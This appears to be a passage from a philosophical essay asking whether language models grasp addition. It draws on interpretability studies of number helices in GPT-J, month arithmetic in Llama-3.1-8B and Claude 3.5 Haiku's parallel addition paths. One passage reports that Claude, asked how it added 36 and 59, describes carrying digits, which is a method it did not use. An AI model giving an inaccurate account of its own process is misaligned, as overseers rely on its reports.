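On one such dial, 4 and 14 share a place, because fourteen steps go once round and end where four steps do. Anyone with only this dial would be doing clock arithmetic, as Omar was when his numbers were hours. Dials with two or five places don't help, since 4 and 14 share a place on those too. A dial with 100 places separates them, but its steps are only 3.6 degrees, so a small inaccuracy could turn 4 into 5. On the dial with two places, 4 and 5 are on opposite sides. A network can therefore use a large dial to find roughly where a number is and small ones to distinguish it from its neighbours. It still needs something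 else, such as position along a straight line, to distinguish 4 from 104.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three language models represent numbers in this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and studied one of them, GPT-J, most closely. GPT-J dates from 2021 and got 80.5% of the sums right. A number's position on a line and on four dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 places respectively, describes GPT-J's internal state for that number well. They call this arrangement a helix because a circle stretched out along a line is a spiral.

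A pattern in a network's activity may have nothing to do with its answers, so researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix to add. For 30+5, for example, they would replace the network's state for 30 with an artificial one, built only from 47's position on the helix, and measure how much this raised the network's score for 52. At the layer where the effect was greatest, the artificial states raised the score by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for the network's real states. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no comparable effect.

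GPT-J computes the sum in stages. Some parts of the network copy the helix positions of the two numbers to the point in the text where the answer will come. Later parts build the helix position of the sum, and the last layers convert it into a numeral. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two positions into one. They found the two numbers before that step and the sum after it, and suppose that the network gets from one to the other by something like the formulas above.

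### One method or many

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Nikankin and colleagues claimed in 2024 that models have no definite method of this kind. Nikankin's group held that particular neurons carry out many small heuristics, or rules of thumb, which together produce the answer. One neuron might favour even answers and another answers in a certain range. The model chooses the correct answer because it gets the most support overall.

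The two accounts are more similar than they sound. A neuron that favours even answers in effect responds to the dial with two places. If a group of such neurons together covers every possible final digit and every range, it works much like an algorithm for adding. If it covers only some sums, "heuristics" is the better word. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that turning dials may be one method among several. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of their three models, the helix position of the sum explains less of the answer than it does in GPT-J.

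Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit exactly. Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the calculation in more detail. One mechanism puts the sum at about 92, another finds that it ends in 95, and a third finds that it ends in 5. Together they favour 95.

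But when someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. This is a correct way to add on paper, but Claude did not use it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, whereas it had to learn to do them without such help.

This gives Ruth a second reason, besides the useless steps that Qwen3-32B wrote down, not to treat a model's account of how it got an answer as a record of what it did. It's less clear that the mismatch counts against the model's grasp of addition. Most adults answer 2+2 from memory, but if a child asks how they know it's 4, they may hold up two fingers on each hand and count them. This shows why the answer is right but has little to do with how they got it, and nobody concludes that they don't understand the sum. Claude was asked about its own procedure and got that wrong, but being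 wrong about one's own mental processes is different from not knowing what addition is.

The picture of Claude's method is also incomplete. Even for short prompts, Anthropic's technique captures only a fraction of what the network does, and some of what it shows may come from the technique rather than the network.

### Six months after August

Llama-3.1-8B represents the names of the twelve months in a circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that it doesn't use this circle to add, though one might expect a network that adds by rotation to do so.

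Asked which month comes six months after August, the network treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. The sum appears around layer 18, but the circle of months can't be reliably found at the position where the answer will come until layers 22 to 25. The network handles days of the week and hours of the day the same way. For all three, it uses the same dials as for ordinary sums, with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 places.

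The best evidence comes from moving states between tasks.

1. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the network's state that carries the answer to 6+8 and put it into a question about months. The network tended to answer February, whatever the question had been.
2. They took the state from "six months after August" and put it into an ordinary sum. The network tended to answer 14, and never named a month.
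3. States from questions whose sums were 3 and 15 both belong to March, but they made the network give different numbers when moved into an ordinary sum.

None of these interventions worked every time. Moving a state from ordinary addition into the other tasks gave the predicted answer in at least 40% of cases, and moving one from months into addition did so in over 60%, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

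Feucht and colleagues traced much of the adding to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the relevant part of layer 18. When they switched these off, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they kept the 28 and switched off all the others in that part, it fell only to 86%. The neurons form groups, one for each size of dial. Two of the neurons deal with odd and even, and without them the network gives more weight to the numbers just above and below the correct answer.

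To find the month six months after August, the network first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. A network that had only memorised facts about months would not need to produce 14, because there is no fourteenth month. Separate methods for months, hours and plain sums could give the same answers, but then there would be no reason to expect an internal state from one task to work in another, or damage to a few neurons to affect all three. Reuse is therefore evidence of one general operation. It also connects that operation with things we can count. Frege wanted an account of number to explain its applications, and here the same part of the network is used both for 6+8 and for counting forward from August.

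Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses parts of its arithmetic even more widely. One component that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in references to scientific papers. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and adding 36 to 1959 gives that year. Replacing this component with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the year the model predicted from 1995 to 1998.

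The operation has limits that a person's grasp of months probably wouldn't have. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of the questions about months correctly when the interval was a year or less, and most of its mistakes came when the answer passed the end of the year. It also couldn't do clock arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24 places when asked in those terms, although it converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues didn't find out how it makes that conversion, and they studied only this model.

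### The same pattern in different networks

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows why we can't conclude that many networks have the same concept of number just because they develop the same dials.

One study examined how networks represent the numbers from 0 to 999. Patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers appeared in every system tested, including current designs, older ones and simple programs that assign each word a fixed list of numbers. The same patterns appeared, without any network, in counts of how often each number occurs in a large collection of text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

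They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a number's remainder from a network's representation of it. A number's remainder on division by 10 is its last digit, and its remainder on division by 2 shows whether it is even or odd. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, probes of a Transformer, the design behind most language models, scored 96 for even and odd and 85 for the last digit. Probes of an LSTM, an older design, scored about 0, even though the LSTM was trained on the same text and its repeating patterns were more prominent.

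In a simplified version of Fu and colleagues' explanation, a network places each number below 100 on a line at the sum of its digits. On average, numbers ending in 4 would lie one place further along than numbers ending in 3, so a pattern that repeats every ten numbers would show up. But 4, 13, 22, 31 and 40 would all lie at the same place, and no probe could tell their last digits apart. They prove more generally that a network must have the repeating pattern to encode remainders in this readable way, but that even an arbitrarily strong pattern doesn't guarantee such an encoding.

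They also altered the Transformer's training text. When they replaced each number with a random one, preserving only how common each number was overall, the pattern survived but probes could no longer read the last digit. When they moved number sequences into texts where the numbers didn't belong, the score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. So the useful part of the representation depends a good deal on which words accompany which numbers. This fits Piantadosi and Hill's view that text is evidence of the connections between people's concepts, although a readable last digit is only a small part of the concept of a number.

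If brain scans showed similar activity in Ruth and Omar whenever they saw a 7, this alone wouldn't show that they think of seven in the same way, because both may just have seen the numeral equally often. The similarity is better evidence if the shared activity carries information about the number, and better still if changing the activity changes their sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether changing a model's internal activity changes its sums, as did Feucht and colleagues, so their results are stronger evidence about addition than the repeating patterns are.

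### Numbers and decimal numerals

The number fourteen is even in any notation, but its numeral ends in 4 only in some. Dials with ten places therefore suit decimal numerals in a way they don't suit numbers themselves. Fu and colleagues tested this by training networks only on sums. Probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 when the sums were in decimal notation, and by 3, 5 and 15 when they were in base 15. In base 16, the repeating patterns came at arbitrary intervals and the probes did no better than chance.

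Decimal notation influences models trained on ordinary text in other ways too. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, where numerals get a third digit. The stray answers in Feucht and colleagues' experiment, such as 114 in place of 14, share their last two digits with the correct ones. These results fit the earlier finding that most models failed when letters replaced the digits, since a mechanism that relies on familiar numerals may not work on unfamiliar ones.

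Llama-3.1-8B treats "August" as 8, even though the word contains no digits. Its arithmetic therefore doesn't depend on numerals appearing in the text, even if decimal numerals explain how that arithmetic is organised. One could say that the model has a concept of number mixed with a concept of numerals. Halbach and Horsten take numbers to be written signs, so on their view this mixture would not be a defect.

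Decimal notation also affects which properties of a number people see easily. Most adults can tell at a glance that 5,738 is even but must calculate whether it is divisible by 3. In Fu and colleagues' Transformer, the last digit was easy to read, while attempts to read the remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 were little more accurate than guessing. People who grew up with another notation would find different properties obvious, but it would be strange to conclude that they meant something else by "two and two make four".

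### Whether a shared concept requires a shared mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz use findings of this kind to argue that models can understand, and they distinguish three grades of understanding. In conceptual understanding, a model connects different presentations of one thing, such as a name, a description and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. In understanding the state of the world, it connects concepts into facts and tracks changes. In principled understanding, it replaces a collection of facts with a rule that produces them all.

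Researchers' main example of a rule is a small network trained on clock arithmetic with 113 places, where 55+71 is 13. Trained on only part of the addition table, it first memorised those sums and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers switched off different parts of the network at different stages of training and found that it had gradually built a mechanism that adds numbers as rotations, like turns of a dial, and had then discarded what it had memorised. Training penalised large internal weights, which favoured one compact mechanism over a long list of facts.

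Beckmann and Queloz regard the result as principled understanding because the rule unifies the cases, is correct and extends to new ones. One can object that a slide rule also works by a correct principle that covers every case within its range, and it understands nothing. They could answer that the network learned its principle rather than having it built in. That difference is real, but it isn't obvious why the origin of a principle should determine whether it is understood. Llama-3.1-8B's failure at explicit clock arithmetic shows that a model can use a principle internally without being able to apply it when asked. Beckmann and Queloz make a related distinction between "crystallized" understanding, which training has fixed, and "fluid" understanding, in which a model works out a new rule during a task. They find much better evidence for the first.

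None of the mechanisms in these studies adds exactly as people do on paper, with columns and carried digits. If sharing the concept of addition required sharing the mechanism, no model studied so far would share it with Ruth. Omar might not share it with her either, because people also use different methods. To add 36 and 59, some people split the sum into 80+15, and others add 60 and take away 1. Someone who once counted 2+2 on her fingers and now knows it by heart would also have changed her concept of addition without noticing.

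So the mechanism matters only because of what else it makes possible. Someone with a method for adding can work out sums that someone who has only memorised a table of 10,000 cannot. A person who remembers that 2+2 is 4 can usually also count it out, explain it to a child and apply it to plates. If she could do none of these things, her memory of the sum would be weak evidence that she had the concept. Ruth should therefore ask whether a model's mechanism supports the inferences and applications that go with addition, which it can do without resembling hers.

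Beckmann and Queloz still see an important difference between models and people. They describe a model as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms that run side by side. A network may contain a sound mechanism for a task and still give a wrong answer because cruder ones outweigh it. For example, models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are implausible. People also take shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people can notice and override them, and look for a few principles that cover many cases. In their view, this is a large part of why people's understanding deserves trust.

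If they are right, a model could have a good mechanism for adding and still add less reliably than that mechanism would suggest. This wouldn't necessarily mean it lacks the concept of addition, since many children know what addition is long before they can override a wrong guess. The comparison with people may also have changed since these studies. They traced addition in models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how a newer system that solves research problems in mathematics adds 36 and 59.

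### What the sceptic can still say

Evidence about mechanisms helps answer a sceptic who suggests that a model computes quaddition. Researchers can look inside the model, as they could with a calculator, for a part that checks whether a number is 57 or more. If the same neurons do the same thing for numbers below 57 as for larger ones, that version of quaddition becomes much less plausible. Researchers would have to look carefully, because parts that respond to size also help a model add, as when Claude estimates that 36+59 is about 92.

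Looking inside a model can also show where a wrong answer came from. Llama-3.1-8B often got questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues moved its internal state from such questions into an ordinary sum, the model gave the correct total (30 in this example, since October is month 10) 63% of the time. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. Ruth might have concluded from the wrong month alone that it couldn't add.

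But the sceptic can ask what makes the network's task addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran their replacement tests only on sums that GPT-J gets right, to reduce noise. This is sensible for studying how GPT-J adds, but it uses addition to choose the evidence. About a fifth of GPT-J's answers to the 10,000 sums were wrong, and the helix alone doesn't establish that these are errors rather than correct values of some stranger function. Kripke made the same point about broken calculators. Finding the number 14 inside a network also doesn't resolve the problem of the relabelled adder, unless one considers the network's inputs and outputs as well.

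Beckmann and Queloz mention a possible answer from Dimitri Mollo and Raphaël Millière. On this view, training keeps the internal states that help a network predict text, and so gives them the kind of function that Millikan attributes to hearts. If a state's function is to stand for 14, it is in error when it occurs for 15. But the training examples are finite, so a sceptic can ask which function those examples select.

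Fu and colleagues encountered this problem in practice when they trained networks on sums whose totals were at most 999, with a single token for each number. These examples are the same in ordinary addition and in clock arithmetic with 1,000 or 1,111 places. The networks didn't all develop the same way of representing numbers. Their representations varied with the training method and the random starting settings, and with one method a network generalised to new sums from one starting point but never from another. When the numbers were longer and took up several tokens, the networks did converge, because each token of the answer was then a problem in clock arithmetic with 1,000 places.

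Even a complete description of a network would leave some sums unsettled. The dials and the line in GPT-J work for numbers of one or two digits, and a numeral too long for the network to take in never reaches them. Asking what a larger network would do raises the same objections as imagining a larger brain for Omar. In any case, Ruth has never looked inside Omar's brain. She believes that he means addition because of how he answers, corrects himself and counts. If she needed to know his mechanism first, she would have to doubt him as much as she doubts the model.
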